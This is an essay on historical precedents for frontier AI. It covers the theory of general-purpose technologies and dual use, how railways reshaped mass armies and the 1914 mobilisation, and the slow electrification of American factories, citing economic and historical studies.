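# Historical precedents for societies absorbing technologies they cannot fully control

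## General-purpose technologies, mobilisation and control

Several times in the past two centuries, states and societies have reorganised around a powerful new technology that no government, company or profession fully controlled. Railways, electricity, industrial chemistry, aviation, nuclear energy and computing each attracted money and people, led to new laws, and made civilian and military life harder to separate. Scholars and policymakers now treat these episodes as precedents for frontier AI, using them as evidence of what will happen with it or what people should do about it. The term "frontier AI" covers the most capable general AI models at a given time and the companies and agencies that build them.

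How well the precedents fit depends on a few concepts. Economists developed the idea of a general-purpose technology, and arms control scholars developed ways to describe the overlap between civilian and military use. The different meanings of "control" need to be separated, because people use the word for several powers and a government can have one without the others.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

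A general-purpose technology keeps improving, finds uses across most of the economy, and pays off fully only when people redesign other things around it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg launched the concept in a paper that circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995, with the phrase "engines of growth" in its title. Until then, most formal theories of growth had represented technology as a single number, as in the equation

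Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y stands for output, K for capital, L for labour and A for the level of technology. In models of this kind, as Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, point out, a rise in A has to raise output and productivity at the same moment. Real economies did not oblige. Robert Solow, a pioneer of growth economics, remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Nor can a single number show how a better electric motor makes it worth someone's while to invent a new machine tool, and effects of that sort are central to the concept.

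*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how armed forces absorb general-purpose technologies, identifies these technologies by the following three characteristics.

Continuing improvement in a general-purpose technology involves a sustained programme of research, beyond the gradual refinement that almost any product undergoes. Whole engineering disciplines, such as electrical engineering and computer science, have developed around such technologies.

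Pervasive use requires many kinds of user and many kinds of use. Ding and Dafoe borrow the example of the screw, which meets only the first requirement. Nearly every industry uses screws, but they all use them to fasten things together.

When a technology depends on complementary innovation, its main benefit arrives only after related technologies and working methods change. A factory that replaced its central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts gained very little. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. According to an International Monetary Fund article (IMF, 2025), steam power similarly required moving workers into factories, and computing required firms to reshape their administration.

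Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but the electric vehicle is not. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, drew this contrast in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The New Bazaar. Electric vehicles are important and keep improving, but their only use is transport. Electricity lights homes, drives machine tools, carries messages and runs computers. Ding also suggests asking which of two technologies transforms the other. He says advances in AI are likely to change the electric vehicle industry, while advances in electric vehicles do little for AI. The same test works for electricity, since electric cars could not exist without it but improving them does little for lighting or refrigeration.

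Defenders of the category admit that its boundary is unclear. Bekar and colleagues define a general-purpose technology by six characteristics instead of three, one of which is that it has no close substitutes. They use this criterion to answer the economic historian Alexander Field, who had offered the felt-tipped pen as an example of a "general-purpose" innovation of little consequence. They also stress that technologies become general-purpose over time. The electronic computer clearly did so between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can name the year.

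Field's deeper objection is that steam, electricity and computing may have too little in common to share a label. Bekar and colleagues reply that every theoretical class ignores some differences, and that what matters is whether the class helps to explain growth. Empirical tests have not settled the dispute. Some economists have concluded from their tests that particular technologies usually listed as general-purpose do not qualify. Bekar and colleagues answer that these tests rest on a misunderstanding of either the theory or what such tests can establish. Petralia (2018) observes that the shortage of convincing evidence has led some to doubt the concept's usefulness. The label is of limited use for comparing historical episodes. It identifies technologies whose effects spread widely and depend on redesign, but it does not indicate how violent or how fast the change will be.

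Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general-purpose technology because astronomers, surgeons and shopkeepers all use them and many later inventions depend on them. Yet lasers fitted into the existing economy without upheaval.

### Mobilisation and diffusion

Mobilisation is the rapid redirection of money, industry, law and people towards a technology, whether by a state, companies or the public. Diffusion is the spread of the technology into ordinary use. In an interview with The Wire China, a news magazine, Ding separated technological change into three phases, which are invention (the initial breakthrough), innovation (its first practical application) and diffusion (its adoption by a whole population of users). He bases his theory of national power on diffusion.

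Governments can mobilise to develop a technology long before it comes into wide use. According to Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the US Army Corps of Engineers formed its Manhattan District in June 1942 and built three new cities for the atomic bomb project. In 1962, the United States had only seven prototype commercial nuclear power plants in operation. A claim that "society adapted quickly" to a technology may therefore apply to its laboratories and budgets but not to its homes and workplaces.

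### Three kinds of control

Control over a technology consists of three separate powers: deciding who may build it, deciding what people use it for, and making sure it behaves as intended.

Governments can control who builds a technology by requiring licences or establishing a monopoly. In 1946 the United States gave a new Atomic Energy Commission authority to develop, promote and regulate nuclear technology for military and civilian purposes, which is about as far as a peacetime democracy has gone in this direction. By contrast, Ruttan notes that the early development of electric power in the United States took place entirely within the private sector.

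Governments can control how a technology is used without controlling who builds it. A country may let any firm make cars and still set speed limits. Between states, control over use usually takes the form of an agreement to give up some military application, and such agreements are hard to reach when the same equipment has peaceful uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the example of a net for clearing debris from orbit, which closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites. The Cold War superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed.

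Control over behaviour concerns the technology itself. It fails when a machine does something that neither its builder nor its user wanted.

Past societies mostly lacked control over who built a technology and how it was used. Private companies or rival states built it whether or not a government approved, and civilian equipment was used in war. Control over how the technology behaved was also imperfect. Boilers burst and aeroplanes crashed, and according to Ruttan, worries about safety, health and the environment had halted the expansion of nuclear power capacity in the United States by the end of the 1970s. But engineers who examined a burst boiler could look for the plate or valve that had failed and design a better one.

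Frontier AI makes a technology's behaviour hard to control in a new way. A large language model is an AI system that learns from huge quantities of text to produce text of its own. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes out its behaviour, which emerges from the training. In the New Bazaar interview, Ding said this causes trouble for the Chinese government, which wants tight limits on political speech but finds models' output hard even to predict. He said its rules have imposed high costs on the companies, and that it has still struggled to regulate the field. A government can thus have great power over the firms that build a model and over how the model may be used, yet remain unsure what the model will produce.

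The unpredictability of language models is new only in degree. Ordinary software also surprises the people who wrote it, so it falls somewhere between boilers and language models in predictability. Still, the older cases are much more useful for understanding who builds a technology and how people use it than for understanding a technology whose makers cannot fully specify its behaviour.

### The line between civilian and military

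A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. Explosives, for example, are used in both quarrying and artillery shells. Vaynman and Volpe regard almost every technology that armies use as dual use to some degree. Ding and Dafoe write that every general-purpose technology is dual use, but that many dual-use technologies have too few applications to be general-purpose.

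Nearly everything is dual use, so the term is not very informative without some measure of how civilian and military uses overlap. Vaynman and Volpe propose two such measures and use them to explain why some arms control agreements succeed and others never form.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like one that a film crew flies. Besides appearance, Vaynman and Volpe consider whether civilian and military versions come off the same production line, whether the owners deploy them in visibly different ways, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Distinguishability can change with time. By the 1970s the American and Soviet space-launch centres, with their rockets above ground, looked nothing like the remote underground silos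 that held missiles, although both drew on the same rocketry.

Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in military organisations and the civilian economy. Ships have high integration because navies and merchants use them for many tasks. Long-range rockets have low integration because they are used mainly to deliver warheads and put things into orbit. Integration can also differ between the military and civilian sides. Armies have whole divisions of armoured vehicles, but civilians use them for little beyond moving cash and other valuables. Chemistry is more deeply integrated on the civilian side, since the chemical industry supplies much of the economy while chemical weapons belonged to specialised units.

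Vaynman and Volpe based their measure of integration partly on the economics of general-purpose technologies. They took the idea of pervasive use from that field and added the cost of each extra unit. A general-purpose technology therefore tends to score high. However, their data cover only weapons and the vehicles or delivery systems that carry them, which leaves out electricity, communications and microprocessors. They expect that most of the technologies they excluded would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but they did not test this case by case.

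### Why these seven cases

Railways, electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies by the usual criteria. Electricity and computing appear on nearly every list, and Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, call electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important so far. The third technology usually listed with them is the steam engine, which most people encountered through railways. Judged apart from steam, railways have only one use, moving goods and people. Bekar and colleagues therefore offer two definitions, a narrow one that requires many uses and a wide one that accepts a single use if most of the economy depends on it. They prefer the wide one, under which railways qualify.

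Scholars disagree about whether aircraft are a general-purpose technology. Ruttan counts them as one. Ding and Dafoe do not, arguing that aircraft propulsion has a limited range of applications and citing a survey of earlier lists in which aircraft never appeared. They add that people speak of the electrification and computerisation of an army but have no such word for aircraft engines. Their argument is sound on the narrow definition, but it is no reason to leave aviation out of a comparison about control, since governments tried hard to control it.

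Industrial chemistry and nuclear energy are included here for what they show about mobilisation and control, whether or not they count as general-purpose technologies. Chemistry has a reasonable claim to the label, and Rosenberg's *Chemical Engineering as a General Purpose Technology* (2009) makes the case for the engineering side. The claim for nuclear energy is weaker. Ruttan lists nuclear power among six general-purpose technologies that owed much to military spending, and credits them all with a pervasive effect on American industry. Vaynman and Volpe describe nuclear technology as significant but niche, costly and isolated from other capabilities. Ruttan's own history fits their description better, since he writes that electrical utilities saw a reactor as "just another way to boil water". A technology that mainly supplies heat for generating electricity lacks the variety of uses that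 the usual criteria require. Nuclear energy nonetheless prompted one of the most intense mobilisations on record and some of the most ambitious attempts at control.

AI, the seventh case, is a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology. Ding told The Wire China that a wider range of other fields cite AI patents than cite biotechnology or blockchain patents, and that a similarly broad range of industries advertises jobs that ask for AI skills. He added that general-purpose technologies are hard to identify before they have had large effects. About twenty years earlier, many people had expected nanotechnology to transform the economy. This is a reason for caution about the other six cases too, since people remember them because they had large effects.

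Technologies as unlike as a locomotive and a language model can be compared only if the questions stay the same. Five apply to every case:

1. Who built the technology? The builders may be private firms, armed forces, universities or some mixture, and the answer often decides which levers a government has.
2. How fast did mobilisation come? Money and law may move years before ordinary users do, and a war or a financial boom can change the pace.
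3. What happened to the line between civilian and military life? Distinguishability and integration give a way to describe the change.
4. What control did governments, companies or international bodies try? An attempt may have aimed at who builds, at use or at behaviour, and success with one of these is no evidence of success with another.
5. What resulted? A measure may have held, failed outright, or lasted only until a war or a rival made it too costly to keep.

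## Railways and mass armies, 1830–1920

Private companies built Britain's first railways to carry goods and passengers between towns. Governments took a larger part in Belgium and France, but trade was the main purpose there too. By 1914 Europe's general staffs had plans to send millions of soldiers over the same tracks.

### From marching to troop trains

When the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, it carried a British regiment 34 miles in two hours, a journey that took two days on foot. Pratt (1915) gives this example in *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest, 1833-1914*, a British history written during the First World War. Pratt was partisan about German ambitions, but later scholars still rely on his account of how armies used trains.

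In 1833 the Westphalian industrialist Friedrich Harkort argued that a railway and a telegraph along the Rhine would let Prussia mass troops against a French crossing before the crossing could develop. Officials dismissed his ideas as "nonsensical fancies". An anonymous 1836 pamphlet used the performance of existing locomotives to show that trains might carry guns and supplies, but that soldiers would arrive sooner on foot.

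Before railways, food limited the size of armies. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield but could not carry weeks of bread and ammunition, so armies fed themselves from the land they crossed. Their size therefore depended on the harvests along the route, and a million men would have quickly emptied any district of food. Supply wagons helped only slightly, because the horses that pulled them also had to eat. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place.

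Trains removed this limit. They delivered soldiers to the frontier rested, in a day or two, then brought up flour, fodder and shells from depots far behind the army. On the return journey they could carry the wounded. German trains moved more than 89,000 sick and wounded men in the war of 1870–71. Railways also made reservists more useful. The state had trained these men for a few years and then sent them home to civilian jobs. It could now call them up and have them at the frontier within weeks, so its wartime army could be far larger than the one it paid for in peacetime.

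An army of this size also needed its orders to travel faster than a messenger on horseback. The electric telegraph, which spread at about the same time as the railways, allowed a headquarters to recall reservists, direct trains and send orders to forces several days' march apart.

### How much the railways mattered

Many political scientists trace the mass army to ideas instead of transport. In their account, the turning point came in 1793, when the French revolutionary government decreed a mass levy of citizens to defend the nation. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested this explanation against the railway. They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, counting each state only while it ranked as a great power. They left out reserves, colonial troops and police, and they measured mobilisation as

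military mobilisation = troops ÷ total population

A country of 40 million people with 800,000 soldiers therefore scores 0.02, or 2 per cent. The measure counts only soldiers, so it is much narrower than mobilisation in the broad sense.

The working paper behind the article, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), which they revised in 2013, gives detailed estimates. They analysed the 443 cases in which a great power was at war in a given year and they knew the size of its forces. In the first step they estimated whether armies changed size after three dates:

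Army size = country constant + a × (after 1789) + b × (after 1859) + c × (after 1970) + error

Each bracket equals 0 before its date and 1 from that date on. The country constant absorbs lasting differences between states, such as geography. The year 1789 marks the French Revolution. In 1859 France made the first significant military use of railways, in its Italian campaign. By about 1970 modern cruise missiles had made it possible to strike from a distance without a large army.

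The estimated change in army size for 1789 was a fall of 24,000 men (standard error 138,000), which is indistinguishable from no change. After 1859 wartime armies were about 2 million men larger on average (standard error 545,000). The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, compared with an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 per cent. After 1970 armies shrank by about 1.2 million men.

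A date captures everything else that changed around that time, so Onorato and colleagues also added the length of each country's railway track. Every additional 1,000 kilometres was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. Adding track length and cruise missiles also reduced the estimated increase after 1859 from 2 million men to about 219,000, which was no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if railways had caused most of the growth. The result is weaker for soldiers as a share of the population. That increase fell only from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points and remained significant, so more than half of it is still unexplained.

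Causation could also run the other way, since governments that wanted big armies may have built more track. Onorato and colleagues respond by citing the economic historian Dan Bogart, who found that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise their railways, but that nationalised systems then grew more slowly than private ones. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which did not need trains to feed its crews at sea. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by more than 1,200 per cent. They concede that other changes favouring land forces could explain the gap. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, the effect of railways on army size remained but was much smaller, at 7,000 to 11,000 soldiers per 1,000 kilometres of track.

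Even in France, the Revolution increased the size of the army less than its reputation suggests. The French army reached 732,000 men in 1794, about twice its previous peak of 364,000 in 1747. That was 2.7 per cent of the population, but the share fell to 1.7 per cent the next year and 1.4 per cent by 1797. Napoleon's army peaked at 800,000 men in 1812, again 2.7 per cent of the population. In 1918 the French army was 6.6 times larger than in 1812, and its share of the population was six times higher.

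The timing is a problem for the railway explanation. Great powers at war in the nineteenth century had on average 1.7 per cent of their people under arms, about the same as in the previous two centuries. The average doubled to 3.4 per cent only in the twentieth century. For Britain, the only country with an unbroken data series, a statistical search for turning points identified 1914 and 1954. The railway results mostly hold when the two world wars are excluded, but railways had been available for decades before most states used them to raise armies of millions. The evidence fits the view that railways raised the maximum size of an army, and that governments reached the new maximum only when a war seemed to require it.

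Nationalism may have mattered more once that limit had risen. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough proxy for nationalism, on the theory that mass schooling taught national loyalty, and found that higher literacy was associated with larger armies only where railway networks were extensive. Longer networks were also associated with universal conscription, under which the rich could no longer buy a substitute, but not with conscription in general, which several states had practised long before the Revolution.

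### Prussia and its allies in 1870

The 1870 war between France and the German states became the standard example of a railway mobilisation. Prussia had been preparing since its war with Austria in 1866, when supplies rushed to the front blocked stations while other places ran short of wagons. A committee under Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, drew up new rules, which the king approved in 1867 and the government kept secret. Under these rules, commissions of army officers and railway officials would run the main lines in wartime.

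Nine lines led to the armies' assembly area, six for northern troops and three for southern ones. According to Pratt, in the eleven days from 24 July to 3 August the railways carried 350,000 men, 87,000 horses and 8,400 guns and vehicles in 1,200 trains. That is about 32,000 men a day, and a train roughly every two hours on each line. HistoryNet, a history magazine's website, puts the total at nearly half a million men in eleven days and adds that the Prussians curtailed civilian traffic to make room.

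Even this stage had faults. Troops bound for Giessen arrived eleven hours late and got their first warm meal after 21 hours of travel. The planners had allowed 40 hours for the journey to Homburg and Neunkirchen, near the French frontier. The first train kept to that schedule, but the next took 90 hours.

The serious breakdown was in supply. Contractors, officers and railway companies sent food forward as fast as they could, to stations with too few sidings and too few people to unload it. Some officers also used loaded wagons as storehouses. Soon a solid jam stretched along the left bank of the Rhine, from Cologne to Frankfurt. On 11 August the authorities banned shipments without an express order from a senior supply officer. Yet on 5 September five lines still held 2,322 loaded wagons, with 16,830 tons of provisions for the Second Army, enough to feed it for 26 days.

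Those figures imply that a single army needed about 650 tons of provisions a day. Horse-drawn wagons had to carry that weight beyond the last usable station, but the First Army, which had started with 2,000 road vehicles for its supply service, had 20 left by 17 October. During the siege of Paris, trains from Germany met barely half the needs of the besieging troops. Captured French stores often kept the invaders from going hungry.

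The French did worse, although they had railways and telegraphs too. On 21 July a general at Belfort telegraphed Paris that he could find neither his brigade nor his divisional commander. By August the station at Reims needed guards against 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers who had lost their units and wanted to plunder the supply wagons. The station at Metz could unload 930 wagons a day, but army officials refused to unload them because they had no orders. The chief supply officer telegraphed that the city had no coffee, sugar or rice, when some of it may well have been in the sidings. The Germans eventually captured about 16,000 French wagons and used them for their own transport.

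Pratt calls the supposed perfection of German railway transport in 1870 "one of the fictions of history". His evidence supports this claim for supply, but less so for the initial movement of troops, where the plan mostly worked. The Prussian staff had authority over the lines but could not keep them clear, because no single body controlled all the traffic.

### Strategic lines, state purchase and seizure

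A railway to a frontier carries freight in peacetime and can carry an invading army in war, so the track shows little about its owner's intentions. In 1842 the Saxon writer Carl Eduard Pönitz proposed a network to defend Germany against France and Russia, and argued that it would also benefit the economy. That same year, speakers in the French parliament warned about Germany's "aggressive lines". Adolphe Thiers, a former French prime minister, wanted priority for a route from the Channel to the Mediterranean, partly because it would speed troops from the Belgian border towards Algeria. According to Mitchell, a historian of French and German railways, most deputies preferred to spread the new lines more evenly, and Thiers's motion failed.

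Military aims mattered more further east. The Habsburg government extended lines to the Russian border and into Italy to secure its frontiers and move troops quickly. Russia used railways to strengthen its borders and rule its empire. Its new line from St Petersburg to Warsaw carried the soldiers who put down the Polish revolt of 1863. In 1913 France and Russia agreed on a major programme of railway building as part of their preparations against Germany.

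Military needs also affected the design of rolling stock. After 1866 the Prussian authorities looked for a way to carry wounded men without keeping hospital trains idle in peacetime. Fourth-class carriages had no internal partitions, so the authorities ordered that all new ones have doors at the ends instead of the sides, which let attendants walk through the train. In peacetime these carriages carried ordinary passengers. In the terms used for dual-use technology, railways had low distinguishability, meaning that their civilian and military uses were hard to tell apart, and they became deeply integrated into both sectors.

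Both sides reorganised their military use of railways after the war of 1870–71. Germany formed a permanent railway battalion in 1871 and the next year moved wartime control of the railways to a military department, so that the army no longer had to bargain with nine ministries and about fifty companies. In 1872 France set up a railway commission of military officers, officials and company representatives. It came to advise the war minister on every new line or junction and on the design of rolling stock. The general staff prepared wartime transport in detail during peacetime.

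Ownership changed more slowly. In Bogart's sample of about twenty countries, the privately owned share of track fell from 93 per cent in 1860 to 82 per cent in 1880 and 74 per cent in 1900. States could control how a network was used in wartime without owning it, provided they had the legal power and experienced people to run it. Charles Owens, a former general manager of a British railway company, recalled telling the war secretary a few years before 1914 that the railways could move troops faster than the army could assemble them, but only if railwaymen managed the lines.

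In January 1862, during the Civil War, the United States Congress authorised the president to take possession of railway and telegraph lines when public safety required it. Abraham Lincoln's government used the power that May, but most northern companies went on running their own trains, and the army directly operated lines mainly in captured southern territory. In December 1917, with traffic backing up behind the eastern ports, President Woodrow Wilson went much further. Despite the country's strong tradition of private railways, he put its main lines under federal operation as a national system. The government paid the owners for the use of their property and returned the lines on 1 March 1920, after a little over two years.

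### Timetables and the war of 1914

The most famous claim about railways and war comes from the British historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". His *War by Timetable* presents this as the climax of the railway age. When the crisis of July 1914 began, every great power had a plan that fixed the movement of its trains months or years ahead. In a television lecture quoted by The Independent, Taylor said that changing a plan would delay mobilisation by at least six months while staff prepared new timetables. On this view, a government risked facing a fully assembled enemy if it waited, but could not easily stop or redirect its forces once it mobilised.

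The claim matters beyond the history of one war because, as Gavin observes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, a chapter on historical analogies for cyber conflict, many concepts in international relations draw on the supposed lessons of July 1914. One such concept is inadvertent escalation, in which states slide into a war none of them meant to start.

Some events of the crisis fit Taylor's account. Russian generals told Tsar Nicholas II that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would wreck any later mobilisation against Germany. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II mistakenly thought that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he asked to send the whole German army east. His chief of staff, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, replied that this was impossible.

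Other facts count against the claim that railway timetables forced the war. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, about two weeks before its army would be ready to attack, so no timetable forced it to act then. The tsar was able to cancel an order for general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July, and he chose to restore it the next day after his ministers argued for it. Moltke's refusal came on the day Germany declared war on Russia, so a war was starting either way, though his plan helped determine where the Germans would attack first.

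Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of international politics, argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* that political leaders had not lost control to their generals. In his account, the leaders understood that general mobilisation would very probably lead to war, and those who ordered it accepted the risk. Hamilton, in *War Planning 1914*, likewise attributes the war to small groups of leaders who acted on their own reading of threats and needs. Their explanation still allows for the influence of railway timetables, which were among the things leaders had to consider.

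Beliefs about speed also went beyond what the technology required. Van Evera (1984) counts railways among the inventions that favoured defenders, along with the machine gun and barbed wire. Yet Europeans increasingly expected the side that attacked first to win a short war. Many planners thought the war of 1870 had proved the value of a fast railway offensive, and paid less attention to how badly supply had failed during it. Politics made the plans even more rigid. In *War by train timetable*, Ham describes an 1889 change that excluded the German parliament and war ministry from war planning, which left army officers with great power over when the country would fight.

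The evidence favours Taylor's critics on why the war began. Railway plans contributed by shortening the time for diplomacy and narrowing the choices that generals offered their rulers. But the decisions that turned a Balkan crisis into a European war were political, and several were made before the timetables could have forced anyone to act.

### Railways and separatism

Governments also hoped that railways would hold their countries together. A line to a remote province could bring schools, officials and, if necessary, soldiers. The historian Eugen Weber described how roads and railways helped turn the peasants of rural France into Frenchmen. Pengl, Müller-Crepon and colleagues (2025), in *The Train Wrecks of Modernization*, tested whether the rest of Europe followed this pattern and found that a first railway usually made ethnic minority regions more likely to seek autonomy or independence.

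Their study examines each area where a non-dominant ethnic group lived within a particular state, year by year from 1816 to 1945. They took settlement areas from 73 historical maps and railway lines from a website built by two French train enthusiasts. The track data run from 1834 to 1922 and leave out England and Wales, so the study excludes the British Isles, including Ireland. They counted a year as separatist if a group seceded, began a separatist civil war, or first produced an organisation that demanded autonomy or independence.

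The main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in separatism in regions that gained a railway with the change over the same years in regions without one. On average, there were about 1.1 separatist events per hundred region-years. A first railway raised the yearly probability of an event by 1.5 percentage points, or by 1.1 points when the comparison was limited to regions of the same country in the same year. A newer version of the method, which better handles lines that arrived at different dates, gave increases of 2.1 and 1.7 points. By all four estimates, the risk roughly doubled or tripled relative to the average.

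Governments may have built lines to places where they already expected trouble. To account for this, Pengl and colleagues simulated a network for each country that added as much track each year as the real one but placed it only to connect as many people as possible, using population figures from before the railways. They used these simulated lines to predict where real ones would go. The estimated effect was 2.3 points, with a wide margin of error. Trends before the first railway were also mostly similar in the regions they compared. The causal case is therefore fairly strong for separatist claims and civil wars, but weaker for successful secession, which was rare and where results depended on the method.

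The effect of railways on separatism depended on which places they connected. Separatism became 0.8 percentage points less likely with a typical (one standard deviation) improvement in travel times to the capital, but 0.3 points more likely where new track connected people within the minority region. Better access to large cities made no clear difference. These results rest on stronger assumptions than the main estimate, because the method used for a first railway does not work for gradual changes in travel time. They suggest that a railway could help both officials and their opponents, and that the opponents often organised sooner. Activists could use the trains at once, while schools and military service needed a generation or more to build loyalty to the state.

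Railways increased separatism mainly among large minorities and in poorer states with weak tax systems, mostly the Russian and Ottoman empires and their successors. Poles, Ukrainians and Belorussians in Russia mobilised, as did Czechs and Hungarians under the Habsburgs. Railways reduced separatism among very small minorities. The increase appeared within five years of the first line, grew larger after about 35 years and tended to fade after 50. The Russian line that brought troops to Warsaw in 1863 was part of a network that later helped Polish separatists, including railway workers, to organise.

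## Electricity in factories and armed forces, 1880–1945

Electricity took much longer to yield benefits than railways, which were useful to merchants and armies as soon as the track was laid. American manufacturers probably first drove machines with electric motors in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Armed forces adopted electrical equipment piecemeal over several decades. In the United States, private companies built most of the early electrical systems, and insurers and governments later set rules on wiring, prices and supply.

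### From steam engine to one motor per machine

In a typical steam-powered factory of the 1880s, one large engine drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, and the holes that let belts pass between floors also let fire spread.

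The first electric motors solved few of these problems, because factory owners kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

During the 1890s some engineers began to divide factory shafting into shorter sections, each turned by its own electric motor. Under this system, called "group drive", each section served one workshop or one set of machines, so a manager could shut down one department and keep another running at night. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent. But power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so the fuel saving came to less than 1 per cent of total cost.

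"Unit drive", with a separate motor for each machine, changed factories much more. It looked wasteful at first because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Each motor had to cover its machine's peak load, while a group motor only had to cover the average load, since its machines rarely all ran at full power together. In return, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes where belts had hung, and extend the building without rehanging shafts. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts supplied many of these reports, so the figures probably show what a good conversion could achieve rather than what the average factory gained.

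### Forty-five years to reach four-fifths

The American census recorded the horsepower of factory motors, and Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, give the series. Dividing it by Devine's totals shows how much of the capacity for driving machinery was electric:

electric share = capacity of electric motors ÷ total capacity for driving machinery

For 1909 that is 4,582 ÷ 18,563, or about 25 per cent.

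| Year | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | All machine-driving capacity (thousand horsepower) | Electric share | Share of motor capacity running on purchased power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 15 | 5,848 | 0.3% | no figure |
| 1899 | 475 | 9,853 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 18,563 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 29,394 | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 43,158 | 78% | 64% |

Electricity took 16 years from its first use in a factory to reach 5 per cent of the capacity driving factory machinery, another 20 to pass half, and 10 more to approach four-fifths. These figures slightly overstate the change because they count a motor turning an old line shaft the same as one built into a lathe, and because unit drive (one motor per machine) needed so much extra motor capacity that it inflated the totals of the 1920s. Nobody collected full statistics on factory layouts, but Devine infers from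 engineers' debates and textbooks that unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War. In 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive (one motor for several machines) for many jobs.

Manufacturing productivity began to grow faster at about the same time. Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that in American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen by half between 1879 and 1919, rose by about 50 per cent in the next ten years.

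The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which offered the electric generator, or dynamo, as a precedent to explain Solow's puzzle about computers and productivity. He suggested that an economy might need a long transition before it could make full use of either machine.

### Why factories waited

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to owners having little reason to scrap old buildings and steam-powered equipment that still worked. The 1920s investment boom gave many firms their first chance to build around unit drive. Toolmakers also had to adapt. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had fitted only 30 per cent of their models for individual motors.

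Power also became cheaper. From about 1914 the real price of electricity from regional companies fell substantially, as large central stations replaced small generators in factory basements. Labour became more expensive at the same time, as war and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe. After 1920 the real hourly industrial wage was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers were reorganising jobs and hiring as well as machines, so electricity was not the only cause of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that earlier studies attribute between a quarter and half of that growth to electricity.

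Damron used state records to follow individual factories in North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not. Their average wages rose, with the largest gains going to the best-paid workers, while labour's share of output fell. Factories were more likely to switch if they ran on steam instead of water power, were owned by a corporation, or stood within about 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. Owners of water-powered mills had already invested in their equipment, and partnerships probably found it harder to raise capital.

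In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) challenge the view that factories were slow to reorganise around electricity. They reasoned that cheap electricity should help most in industries that had always used a lot of power, so they compared the productivity gap between heavy and light users of power in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant with the same gap elsewhere. Heavy users near a plant had gained an extra 4 per cent in productivity by 1900 and about 11 per cent by 1920. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, the gain did not appear until 1930, much as in earlier research. They conclude that the main barrier was the price of electricity, or the lack of supply, and that firms could reorganise quickly once they had cheap power.

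This result weakens the claim that factories needed decades to learn how to use electricity. The country as a whole still adopted it slowly, since most places had no cheap hydropower in 1900. The study has figures for electricity use by county and industry only for 1920, and infers the rest from distance and past demand for power. Expensive electricity best explains why much of the country waited. Many factories that had motors kept their shafts because of sunk investment.

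### Effects on armed forces

Ding and Dafoe extended the economists' account to war. They expect a general-purpose technology to strengthen armed forces directly, through many separate applications, and indirectly, by raising industrial output, but only after a long delay. They expect forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry to benefit most. Other scholars, including Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, had suggested that technologies led by private companies spread easily and so tend to narrow military gaps.

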